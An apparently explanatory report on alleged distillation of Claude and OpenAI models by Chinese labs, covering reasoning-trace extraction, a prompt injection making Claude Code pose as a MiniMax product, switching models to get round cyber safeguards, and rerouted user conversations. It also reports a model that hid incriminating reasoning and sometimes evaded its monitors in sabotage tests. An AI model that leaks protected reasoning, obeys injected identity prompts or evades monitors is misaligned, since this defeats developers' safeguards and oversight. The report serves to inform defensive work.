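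An agentic exercise also needs an environment, such as a copy of a software project with a bug and tests that pass only when the bug is gone. Building such environments by hand is slow. Anthropic says Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct developers' environments from transcripts of coding sessions. A transcript often includes the files the programmer opened, parts of the code and the error messages, which may be enough for a strong model to rebuild a working piece of the project. Xiaomi could then have its own model attempt the repair thousands of times, whereas the transcript alone would have given it one example.

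Claude can also clean data that a lab already has. Real conversations contain typing errors, repeated questions and abandoned attempts, and a student model trained on them learns those too. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi had Claude turn long conversations into cleaner exchanges and write both sides of imaginary conversations between a developer and a model. Zhipu allegedly used Claude to score and filter training data and to put harvested reasoning into a consistent format.

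Researchers also clean reasoning traces in open work. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had two openly available teacher models, including one Qwen model, each write about 283,000 correct traces. Two other models then shortened the traces to 8.6 to 21 percent of their original length, which cut training tokens to 12 to 30 percent of what the full traces required.

Zhipu may have used Claude mostly for cleaning data. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June and says that most of them went into cleaning distilled outputs. It counted 770,609 exchanges, about a quarter of the total, passing through what it calls Zhipu's "CoT-extraction cleaner". If both claims are right, Zhipu must have had other cleaning steps. Many of the cleaning requests would have contained text that Zhipu had already harvested, so they can't each represent a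 new training example for GLM.

### The targets, lab by lab

Almost every account of what the labs wanted includes coding, usually as an agentic task. The table covers the five labs, other than Zhipu, for which Anthropic or the US agencies published a list of targeted abilities. Zhipu's campaign is discussed below. For Xiaomi and SenseTime, Anthropic mostly described where the data came from.

| Lab | Targets reported by Anthropic | Further targets reported by NSA, CISA and FBI |
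|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning on varied tasks; rubric-based grading; politically safe rewrites | Legal work; several kinds of writing; coaching; agentic functions |
| Moonshot | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; computer use; computer vision | Mathematics |
| MiniMax | Agentic coding; tool use and orchestration | Chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Alibaba | Agentic tasks; software engineering; kernel development; long tasks | Customer-service dialogue; image and character creation |
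| StepFun | Not accused | Coding; agentic functions |

Code is practical to collect because a program can run the tests and discard the answers that fail. The blog Interconnected argues that labs distill mainly to fill gaps in their data quickly, in areas such as coding and computer use. It says this is why Anthropic's February post named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, all independent labs that struggle to get good data. The argument about gaps is convincing, but the explanation of which labs distill looks weaker now that Anthropic attributes far more exchanges to Alibaba, an enormous company with many sources of data, than to any independent lab.

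Moonshot's interest in computer vision probably comes from its interest in computer use. A computer-use agent is given a goal and a screenshot, and it responds with the next action, such as a click at a certain point. Each step can serve as a training example, with the screenshot as the input and the action as the target, but a student model that can't read the screen won't learn much from it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies listed agentic reasoning, coding and data analysis, and computer vision among Moonshot's targets. The wording is so close to Anthropic's from February that the agencies may have been repeating it.

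The kernels that Alibaba allegedly asked about are probably the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Faster kernels get more work out of each chip, which matters to a Chinese company that can't freely buy the best chips. Alibaba could use Claude's code directly and also train Qwen to write more of it. The long tasks are valuable because a record of several hundred steps includes places where the model checked its work, found a mistake and went back, which short answers rarely include.

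NSA, CISA and FBI list "SFT optimization" among the capabilities that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled, and also list RL for Moonshot. These entries are unclear because SFT and RL are training methods rather than abilities like mathematics. The agencies may mean that the labs collected data for those methods, or that the labs asked American models how to carry them out better. Asking for advice would be engineering help rather than distillation.

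Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude generate "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. This task stands out among the targets because Claude has no obvious special talent for it. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

Anthropic published no example, but a pair might consist of a question about why a certain dissident is in prison and a replacement question about how China's courts are organized. If DeepSeek paired the original question with an answer to the replacement, SFT would teach its model to change the subject. DeepSeek could also have used the pairs to train a separate filter that catches sensitive questions before they reach the model. In both cases, using Claude would have saved DeepSeek from writing thousands of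 examples by hand.

Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax's campaign was still running. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Switching takes very little technical effort, since the model name is one setting in each request, but the speed of the switch suggests that someone was following Anthropic's releases closely and wanted to train on the better model's outputs immediately.

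However, many ordinary programmers also switch to a new model the day it comes out. Anthropic later alleged that MiniMax secretly ran a reseller. If some of the February traffic came from that reseller's customers, they could have caused part of the switch without any decision by MiniMax. The switch would be better evidence of distillation if the same repeated prompts had moved from the old model to the new one, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did.

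### Zhipu's search for hacking skills

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Anthropic, Zhipu researchers ran a campaign before the release to extract the hacking skills of leading American models. They used public data on software vulnerabilities to build capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak program to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. They then had another US developer's top model solve the challenges, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's responses.

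The flag already proves that an attack worked, but a grader can also judge how far a failed attempt got, or which of five successful ones explains its method best and would make the best training example. Anthropic probably knows what happened on a competitor's model because the grading requests to Opus would have included that model's answers. Anthropic does not name the competitor, but OpenAI is a plausible guess. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the US agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, though the accusation isn't specifically about hacking.

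Zhipu had first tried Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic says that Fable's cyber safeguards degraded these attempts until Zhipu gave up, and that Zhipu employees switched to Opus 4.6 and the competitor's model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Anthropic quotes nothing the employees wrote to support this strong claim about motive, which is also good publicity for Fable. Still, safeguards could plausibly have this effect, because a collector who asks for a working attack and gets a refusal has nothing to train on, except perhaps the refusal itself.

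If Anthropic is right, safeguards meant to stop hackers also make a model's hacking skills harder to distill, though they probably do little to keep its other skills from being distilled. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September report, in which only one distillation case, apparently Zhipu's, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model.

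The episode would also mean that one developer's safeguards mostly lead a collector to use another developer's model. Zhipu needed only one other strong model that would solve the challenges, and it allegedly found one. Anthropic's older model then did the grading, so strengthening the safeguards on its newest model wasn't enough.

GLM-5.3 turned out to be good at hacking, but its predecessor, GLM-5.2, already was. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in between 64 and 100 percent of simulated tests. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same on narrow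 tasks, but on longer exercises it put GLM-5.2 level with the older Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.6 may therefore have been grading material for a student about as skilled as itself. Its grades could still be useful, because recognizing a sound attack is usually easier than inventing one. But any large improvement would have had to come mainly from the other American model or from Zhipu's own training. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test that uses real-world security problems. GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security tests. A student can't easily outscore its teachers by imitation alone, so the CyberGym result suggests that RL contributed a good deal.

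Zhipu credits its own training. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, quotes the company as saying it kept the GLM-5.2 base model and scaled up only post-training, the stage that includes SFT and RL. Zhipu said it used more environments, more diverse tasks and more compute. Lambert concludes that distillation was not the major factor, because a lab can't simply distill environments or the infrastructure to run them. But Anthropic's account is compatible with Zhipu's. Zhipu could have built the hacking challenges itself from public data, as Anthropic says it did, and still used American models to solve them and grade the solutions.

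### How the industry's own list compares

The Frontier Model Forum published its list of distillation methods and targets on 23 February, the same day Anthropic made its first accusation. The list indicates what the industry was looking for at the time, but it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's findings, because Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum. The Forum says each method also has benign uses, which makes detection difficult.

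The Forum groups the targets into mathematical and scientific reasoning, agentic coding and tool use, processing images and other media, and general reasoning. The published accusations focus heavily on agentic coding, and images feature mainly in the case against Moonshot. The Forum has no category for political rewrites. It discusses hacking mainly as a danger of advanced coding skills, whereas Zhipu allegedly built a distillation campaign around hacking.

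The Forum's five methods fit less well. Two simple ones are collecting answers as synthetic data and getting a model to write out its chain of thought with each answer. In a third, the collector submits a chain of thought and asks the model to criticize and improve it. This resembles Zhipu's cleaning, but the Forum expects the collector to study the criticism for clues to how the model reasons, while Zhipu apparently only wanted tidier traces.

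The Forum also includes grading, but it means cases where a collector asks the grader to explain its whole method and then trains on the explanation. DeepSeek would have needed only the scores to use Claude as a reward model.

In the remaining method, the student and teacher answer the same prompts, and a third model, the discriminator, learns to tell their answers apart. The student earns a reward whenever the discriminator classifies its answer as the teacher's. Anthropic has not attributed this method to any of the labs. The Forum's list has no separate entry for rebuilding environments or cleaning a lab's other data, both of which Anthropic described in September.

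### Training, engineering and testing

A Chinese AI lab might send requests to Claude to train on the outputs, to get help with its engineering, or to evaluate a rival's model. Only the first is distillation. All three violate Anthropic's regional ban, so a lab's use of fraudulent accounts doesn't show which purpose it had.

The most explicit description of training concerns Alibaba. Anthropic says the company saved Claude's written-out reasoning and converted it into SFT data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It says Alibaba also went beyond distillation, using Claude for engineering work to develop internal infrastructure, advance its research on model architecture and build RL environments. In February, however, Anthropic had counted creating RL tasks among the goals of distillation. Tasks and environments are borderline because the student model practices on what the teacher model wrote but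 doesn't learn to reproduce it. If they don't count as distillation, some of the traffic Anthropic described in February may not either.

SenseTime allegedly did both as well, buying transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude to use in distillation and having Claude write the software for the process and launch and monitor the training runs. Only the transcripts would have shaped what SenseTime's model learned, because the software just delivered them for training, as any competent programmer's code would have done.

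In engineering, MiniMax reportedly used Claude Code on its own software. NSA, CISA and FBI also say that the company tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product through prompt injection, which is inserting text that overrides a model's instructions. A lab collecting training data might do this to avoid having to remove Claude's name from every transcript. But a company might also do it to give its engineers a coding tool under its own brand, so the trick is weak evidence that MiniMax trained on the outputs.

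The descriptions of Moonshot and Xiaomi mainly concern training. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also passed Claude's answers to their own customers, which would be a kind of resale even if they never saved the text.

None of the published accounts describes a lab that was mainly testing Claude. A test usually consists of a few hundred or a few thousand fixed questions, which the lab sends to each model once or a few times. Testing can't plausibly explain the millions of exchanges attributed to Alibaba or MiniMax. Thirty tests of 1,000 questions, each run five times, could account for the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek in February, but the content Anthropic describes doesn't fit with testing. A lab doesn't need to ask for politically safe rewrites, or for the imagined reasoning behind a finished answer, to find out how well Claude performs.

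DeepSeek's grading requests are more ambiguous. A lab may send its model's answers to Claude with a rubric either to measure the model's progress or to get rewards for RL, and the individual requests can be identical. The difference is in what the lab then does with the scores on its own computers. A long series of requests could still reveal RL training, because Claude would receive many attempts at the same questions, and the attempts would tend to improve from day to day as the student model learned. Anthropic could look for such a trend in its logs, but it has published only its conclusion that Claude served as a reward model.

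## Hidden reasoning: why it is protected and what was reportedly extracted

Before Claude answers the bakery question, it might consider whether bad weather explains the fall in sales, find that the table has no weather data, add up the opening hours wrongly, notice the mistake, and then compare sales per hour. Little of this appears in the answer, which gives a student model only the correct comparison to train on. The reasoning trace also includes examples of dropping a bad idea and catching an error.

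Developers hide a model's reasoning trace largely because it is good material for training other models. OpenAI describes "protected reasoning" as the model's internal record for working through a task, and says that extracting it can reveal information withheld from the final answer. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) ranked chain-of-thought extraction among the most urgent forms of distillation. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic later tested student models on SWE-bench Verified, which measures the ability to fix bugs in real software. A student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for training on summarized traces. OpenAI found a similar but less consistent advantage on two hacking tests.

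Both companies also cite the safety risk that a lab can copy a model's skills without its safeguards against misuse. Even without that risk, they would have a commercial reason to hide the traces.

### What the customer receives

In the bakery example, the reasoning summary that OpenAI shows customers might include only the model's comparison of sales with opening hours and the one shop that stood out, without the false starts or the corrected sum.

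A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's software resends the conversation so far with each new one. If it sent back only the summary of the model's thinking, the model would have to redo part of that thinking at the customer's expense. Developers therefore also return data that the customer can store but not read. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for programmers, describes encrypted "thinking blocks" that the customer's software sends back with the next request. Anthropic's September report also describes a "thinking signature", a reference that its service uses to look up the original trace.

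In either case, the service recovers the readable trace and gives it to the model. Encryption can't protect the trace at that point, because the model has to read it and then write text that the customer will see. The trace stays secret only if the model never repeats it, so a collector who can get the model to repeat it doesn't have to steal a key or break into a server.

### The July campaign against OpenAI

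OpenAI says that in July 2026, operators got its models to restate, in readable form, protected reasoning from a different conversation. The earliest activity dates from 1 July and stayed low for about three weeks. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw about 16,000 requests that fit the extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI "fully disrupted" the operation, CyberScoop reported.

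The requests on those two days averaged about four per user. A per-account usage limit would not have caught that, so OpenAI presumably found the users by what they asked for. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, and it tied only a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot.

*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the fullest press account of OpenAI's later defenses, points out that the 16,000 requests are attempts. OpenAI has not reported how many succeeded, how much reasoning came out, or whether anybody trained a model on it. Even if all had succeeded, 16,000 traces would be only 2 percent of the roughly 800,000 worked solutions that DeepSeek used to train its smaller R1 models. But the figure covers two days out of four weeks, and the 15,000 users may have sent many more requests on the other days. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further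 details "for security reasons".

It is also unclear how quickly OpenAI noticed. CyberScoop wrote that the company first spotted the activity on 1 July, which would mean it took four weeks to stop it. OpenAI itself refers to the "earliest observed activity", which investigators could have found later by searching old logs. In that case, the company may have reacted within days of the surge.

The vulnerability is better established than the campaign. Outside researchers reported a similar one to OpenAI in August, before the company had published anything about it. OpenAI says that it has fixed the vulnerability, that other developers' models had the same one, and that it has shared information about the incident with groups including the Frontier Model Forum.

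### Anthropic's claims about four labs

OpenAI called the operators' method "novel" on 30 September, but Anthropic had described much the same method twenty days earlier and attributed it to Moonshot and DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, both labs saved the references that Claude returned in place of its reasoning and later got Claude to turn them back into full traces. This gave DeepSeek reasoning from Anthropic's Opus models that it would otherwise have seen only as summaries. Moonshot took some of its material from customers' requests that it had passed to Claude, and also extracted traces it had harvested by other means.

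Two competing developers reported the same weakness within a month of each other, and both linked its use to Moonshot. Their reports make it likely that somebody exploited the weakness on both platforms. They are weaker evidence that Moonshot was responsible, because the two companies exchange indicators and may have relied on some of the same clues.

Alibaba's reported method was simpler because it did not require recovering a stored trace. Anthropic says that Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 write out their reasoning in the visible part of the reply. This reasoning may have differed from the hidden kind, because Claude produced it as part of an answer and could have left out its false starts, but it would still have shown the steps.

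Zhipu allegedly recorded reasoning from Opus 4.8, a newer model, over ten days in June. Anthropic doesn't explain how Zhipu extracted it. The 770,609 exchanges in Zhipu's cleaning step are the closest any disclosure comes to a count of extracted traces, though Zhipu may have cleaned some traces more than once. For the other three labs, Anthropic gives only total exchanges, without saying how many yielded reasoning.

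According to AI News's summary of Anthropic's February disclosure, DeepSeek's operation (about 150,000 exchanges) had Claude set out its logic step by step, and Moonshot's (3.4 million) later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek's requests at the time asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would have produced a plausible explanation written after the fact. By the summer, if Anthropic is right, DeepSeek was getting the reasoning Claude had actually done. The NSA, CISA and FBI also list chain-of-thought extraction among the labs' advanced tactics.

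One lab, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique, to find out which ones would get it to reveal its hidden reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority. The lab then ran a larger campaign, whose size Anthropic doesn't give, using the techniques that had worked. Even if 99.9 percent of the requests had failed, the lab would have had about a dozen working techniques, and it could have repeated any of them from thousands of accounts until Anthropic noticed.

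Anthropic is in a good position to know whether extraction worked, because it can compare a reply with the original reasoning trace. Outsiders, including the collectors, can't make that comparison, so collectors may sometimes have mistaken an invented explanation for the real trace.

### Binding reasoning to its conversation

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly extracted Claude's reasoning by getting it to read a trace outside the conversation that produced it. Other operators stayed in the same conversation but changed the text before the trace, which could also get Claude to print its reasoning. Anthropic calls this a common and publicly documented technique.

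Anthropic's response is called preserved thinking. When a customer's software sends back a thinking block, which contains Claude's earlier reasoning, the service checks that the instructions, tools and messages before it have not changed since Claude wrote it. If anything has changed, the service returns an error. Programmers can choose to have the service remove the block instead, and Claude then continues without that reasoning.

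Anthropic introduced the check with Fable 5.1 and at first applied it only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Older accounts remain exempt on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. An operator who had opened accounts in the spring could therefore keep using them on those models, and resellers could presumably charge more for such accounts. The check covers everyone on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

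On four of its recent models, including Fable 5.2, Anthropic also restricts the use of each thinking block to the account that created it and linked accounts. The company says this protects privacy, since a trace may contain personal information that nobody notices in a shared transcript. It says the restriction also prevents a banned operator from moving stored thinking blocks to a new account and extracting the reasoning there.

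日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI made similar changes in GPT-6.2. The service ties reasoning to the conversation it came from and discards it if someone edits an earlier message. Both companies also restrict older models from reading newer models' reasoning. Without that rule, a collector could take a trace from the best model and feed it to the older model with the weakest protections.

These checks inconvenience some ordinary customers. A coding agent that has worked for hours may replace its first hundred messages with a short summary, because long conversations are slow and expensive. The service treats this change as tampering. The model then loses its later reasoning and has to redo it, which takes more time and tokens, and its answers may get worse. Both developers offer tools for shortening a conversation without this loss, but the programmer has to rebuild the agent around them.

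### Catching the requests and the leaks

Binding doesn't help against Alibaba's reported method, in which Claude wrote its reasoning directly in a reply. The developer has to recognize the request or the reply to stop that.

OpenAI does both, according to 日本時事新聞. It trains the model on attacks that have worked before, so that it refuses similar ones but still answers ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks what the customer sends, and another checks what the model writes, including the values it passes to outside tools. A model could, for example, put its reasoning into a database query without showing any of it in the answer.

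When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it redirected requests that its classifiers flagged as suspected distillation to Opus 4.8 and informed the user, according to the launch post quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. This protected Fable 5 but gave the distiller an answer from another strong model, whose reasoning Zhipu allegedly harvested in June. By September, Anthropic was blocking requests it confidently linked to distillation and banning the accounts.

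Anthropic also tried to discourage repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September customers have had to pay for requests that its more accurate safeguards block, 许 reported. The charge alone won't deter a company, since at an assumed ten cents per request, a trial of twelve thousand techniques would cost $1,200. The limits and bans are probably more of a nuisance, especially since Anthropic says it has acted against some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack.

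In October, Anthropic reported a drop of 90 to 99 percent in harvested reasoning. The figure comes from real campaigns, which makes it more useful than a laboratory test, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes. If some operators switched to a technique that its classifiers don't detect, the reasoning they extracted would go uncounted and the reported drop would be too large. 日本時事新聞 describes the figure as covering Anthropic's own platform. If so, it may leave out traffic through the cloud companies that also sell Claude.

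Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. It adds that doing nothing is easier for a developer, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic must therefore have earned money from this traffic before it began refusing it.

### From 54.0 to 0.2 percent

OpenAI published a test of its defenses on 20 November. It set six AI models to extract reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from early September, and from GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November. The attacking models could see only what an outside user sees, and they changed their approach according to the replies they got. They had two goals, and 日本時事新聞 gives the average success rates for each:

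| Reasoning the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defenses | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defenses |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question in the conversation | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The first rate fell by a factor of 270 and the second by a factor of about 25. Binding probably explains part of this difference. It protects reasoning that must be sent back to the model in a later request, but it can't do much while the model is still working on the current question, so OpenAI has to rely on training and classifiers at that stage.

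OpenAI stopped the July campaign five weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra, yet its own attackers could still extract earlier reasoning from that model 54.0 percent of the time. Either the company hadn't fixed the July bug by launch, or the fix left other methods open.

The improvement looks real, but the test doesn't isolate its cause, because the model and the defenses changed together. OpenAI says it has also begun applying some of the new defenses to GPT-6 Astra, and retesting that model could separate the two effects. OpenAI also ran the test itself and trained its model on past attacks. If the six attackers mostly tried variations on those attacks, a new kind of attack might do better than 0.2 percent.

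The average success rate is also a poor guide to the risk, because a collector needs only a few techniques to work. If the unnamed lab's twelve thousand techniques had each had a 0.2 percent chance of success, about 24 would have worked. The lab could then have used only those 24, and its success rate in the larger campaign would have been far above 0.2 percent until OpenAI found and blocked them. The outcome of a real campaign depends on how long a successful technique keeps working, which the test didn't measure. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, since it advises other developers to record successful attacks and retest them whenever they update their defenses.

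A developer can also lower the success rate by refusing more requests of every kind. Anthropic has published its rate of wrongly blocked requests, but OpenAI's November post does not include one, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from refusing customers who only wanted an explanation.

### The objection from paying users

Customers pay for the tokens a model uses to reason, even though they can't read them. O'Shei, a software specialist, objects to this on his blog, less because of the money than because customers lose a warning. A company may let an agent work on its systems for hours, and the agent's reasoning is often the first place someone could notice that it has stopped following instructions. O'Shei concedes that a chain of thought isn't always reliable, but he argues that if fewer people can read it, a bad process runs longer, and the customer may discover the problem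 only after the agent has destroyed something.

Suppose a company tells an agent to free up disk space. The trace might include the thought that the old backups are large and nobody has opened them in a year. The summary might read only "looking for large files." An engineer who read the trace could stop the agent before it deleted the backups, but one who read only the summary might not realize they were at risk.

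The new defenses are only part of the cause of this. OpenAI and Anthropic were already withholding the full traces from customers, and most of their autumn changes block attempts to read them anyway, so customers who never tried have lost little. But OpenAI's usage policy of 20 November expressly forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning, so an engineer who tried this to find out why an agent had misbehaved would now clearly be breaking the rules.

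OpenAI's November post contains an argument against showing customers the traces from harmless tasks while hiding the rest. In the company's training comparison, the teacher did only programming and defensive security work, but students that received its full traces generally became better at exploiting vulnerabilities than those that received summaries. OpenAI concluded that a large supply of traces can pass on skills beyond the original tasks, even if those tasks were permitted. This is a stronger reason to avoid publishing traces in bulk than to refuse a few hundred of them to a hospital investigating an accident.

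The developers also answer that they monitor the reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't address the objection directly, says that the company monitors complete chains of thought when its own staff use the model. It has also added monitoring for misaligned behavior, meaning actions that go against what the developer or user intended, to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. An automatic monitor can read far more traces than customers would. But it lacks the information that this particular company needs its old backups, and the customer has to trust OpenAI to report a fault in its own product.

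The monitor may also be getting less reliable. In the same overview, OpenAI says Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. This somewhat weakens O'Shei's case, because customers would be reading the same less informative traces. It weakens OpenAI's answer at least as much, and outside researchers would need the traces to find out how bad the problem is.

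## Users' conversations said to have been passed to Claude

A lab that wants to train on Claude's answers needs questions to ask it. The lab can invent them, as in the bakery example, or use the ones its own customers send. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic alleged that several Chinese labs passed their customers' conversations to Claude for this purpose, and that another bought conversations from outside.

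Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using three methods to get Claude's answers to users' requests. It accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of live rerouting, in which a lab sends a customer's request to Claude and presents the answer as its own model's. For example, a programmer who asks Moonshot's Kimi to fix a payment page would receive Claude's fix as if Kimi had written it. Of the three methods, only this one deceives customers about which model is answering them. Anthropic accuses Xiaomi of later replay, in which the lab's own model answers the user, but the lab saves the session and afterwards puts the same request to Claude. It accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of conversations in which users knowingly used Claude through an intermediary, which kept copies and sold them.

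### Live rerouting by Moonshot and DeepSeek

Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through a proxy service's 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The vast majority went to Claude Opus. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

That is about 30,000 requests a day. A programmer with a coding agent can send 300 in an afternoon, so a hundred programmers could have produced that many. Anthropic doesn't say how many customers were involved or what share of Kimi's traffic this was, so most Kimi users may never have received an answer from Claude.

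DeepSeek was reportedly more selective. Many programmers use its models through other companies' coding tools, such as OpenCode or Anthropic's Claude Code, which include recognizable text in each request. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched for this text, tagged the users who sent it, and relayed requests from some of them to Opus. Anthropic attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, but doesn't say how many were relayed user requests.

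Coding tools are a sensible source of training data. When Claude proposes a change to a customer's payment page, for example, the tool can apply it on the customer's computer, run the tests and report that two failed, and Claude tries again. The lab gets a record of Claude working through a real problem, while the customer supplies the project, the computer and the tests. The customer's next message also helps the lab judge Claude's answer, since "It still charges twice" indicates a bad answer and a request for something new suggests a good one.

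Real requests also vary in ways that are hard to invent. People paste in half an error message, forget to mention the important file, and change their minds. A student model trained on such sessions gets practice with the kinds of requests its customers make. The variety makes the collection harder to detect, because rerouted requests lack the repetition that Anthropic had listed in February as a hallmark of distillation.

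### Xiaomi's stored sessions

Xiaomi allegedly saved customers' full sessions with its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude to generate data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests from over 1,500 accounts. It found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's answers to its customers.

Replay gives the lab time to choose the best sessions, but the programmer's recorded replies may not fit what Claude does. For example, if MiMo changed the payment button, the programmer might have replied that the button no longer worked. That reply would make no sense to Claude if it had changed the server's code instead. To avoid this, Xiaomi could keep MiMo's steps in the transcript and ask Claude only for the next one, or it could rebuild the project and let Claude start again. The mismatch may explain why Xiaomi allegedly had Claude reconstruct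 programmers' environments and write both sides of imaginary conversations.

Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi planned the collection, but says only that Xiaomi "may have" used a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to attract sessions for distillation. Xiaomi launched the model with the trial and later extended it, and the bulk of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing is consistent with a plan, but about as consistent with Xiaomi deciding what to do with the logs after it had them, since companies often give a new model away to win over programmers.

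The terms of free offers often let the provider keep prompts and train on them, so some users may have agreed to that. They are much less likely to have agreed to Xiaomi sending their sessions to another company through a proxy service.

### SenseTime's purchases

The claim about SenseTime is the least detailed. Anthropic says SenseTime's distillation data included transcripts from third-party vendors, taken from apps or routing services that had logged their users' exchanges with Claude. It doesn't name the vendors or say how many transcripts SenseTime bought. A sale between two other companies would not appear in Anthropic's traffic, so Anthropic probably learned of it from the requests in which SenseTime had Claude write and run its distillation software.

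The trade is plausible. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also describes proxy services that harvest users' requests and sell the logs. But buyers can't be sure which model produced the logs. The article cites a study by CISPA, a German research center for information security, in which a proxy's "Gemini-2.5" scored 37 percent on MedQA, a set of medical questions, compared with 83.82 percent for the real model through Google's API. The proxy was probably passing off a weaker model as Gemini, and a vendor of "Claude" transcripts could likewise be selling another model's output, knowingly or not.

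### What Anthropic read

Some of the relayed conversations contained material that its owners probably would not have knowingly sent to an American company. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with China's army, uploaded data on one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, including some outside army facilities, and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Another user, an engineer building a system for a large state-owned enterprise, revealed internal code and live login credentials from several major Chinese companies.

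DeepSeek allegedly relayed requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police. Their tool used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records. Another customer, who was working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defense ministry, exposed credentials for a government database. An employee of a Chinese technology company shared the full specifications of its flagship AI program.

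The Xiaomi sessions contained names, contact details and corporate data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Many of the sessions came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, though Anthropic says it has no indication that they included Americans' data.

Anthropic must have inspected some of these conversations closely, since it knew where the cameras were and what the user wanted to find out. It calls the credentials "live" without explaining how it knew, though a session might have shown a successful login. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic says it searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also says AI providers can see threats in real-world use that even governments can't.

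To investigate fraudulent accounts, a company has to look at what they do, but Anthropic's ability to look also makes rerouting dangerous for these customers. The report says that Anthropic shared intelligence from its cases with authorities "where appropriate". It doesn't specify whether this intelligence included the customers' material, or whether anyone warned the companies whose credentials Anthropic had seen.

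The proxy service may be an even worse recipient, because it can read the same requests and, according to Anthropic, may well be paying with stolen cards. The engineer's credentials could therefore have reached a criminal as well as Anthropic. Anthropic thinks the labs' practices probably violate privacy laws and the labs' own terms of service, but it doesn't name a law.

Anthropic chose these examples from a very large number of requests. Examples involving an army, a police force and a Russian defense agency are bound to interest the US government and alarm the Chinese government. Most of the other conversations were probably much less notable.

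### Other explanations for the traffic

Moonshot might have sent some requests to Claude when its own servers were full, instead of making customers wait. That would still mislead customers, but it would not be distillation. The choice of Opus counts against this explanation, because a company that only needed spare capacity could have used one of Anthropic's cheaper models. A shortage of capacity also doesn't explain why DeepSeek would pick out users of particular coding tools, or why either lab would extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic could check whether the requests came at Kimi's busiest hours, but it hasn't published their timing.

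A comparison test would explain the relaying better. A lab could give some customers Claude's answers and see whether they accepted more of the code or came back more often. It would want a small, well-defined group, such as the users of one coding tool, and it would save the results. But it would not need Claude's hidden reasoning, and the lab could still train on the saved answers afterwards.

A reseller could also have sold access to "Kimi" and used Claude to answer, without the lab's knowledge. Resellers who swap models usually profit by replacing an expensive model with a cheaper one, as in the CISPA study. Opus normally costs more than Kimi, so this switch would make sense mainly for a reseller that had stolen API keys or wanted transcripts to sell.

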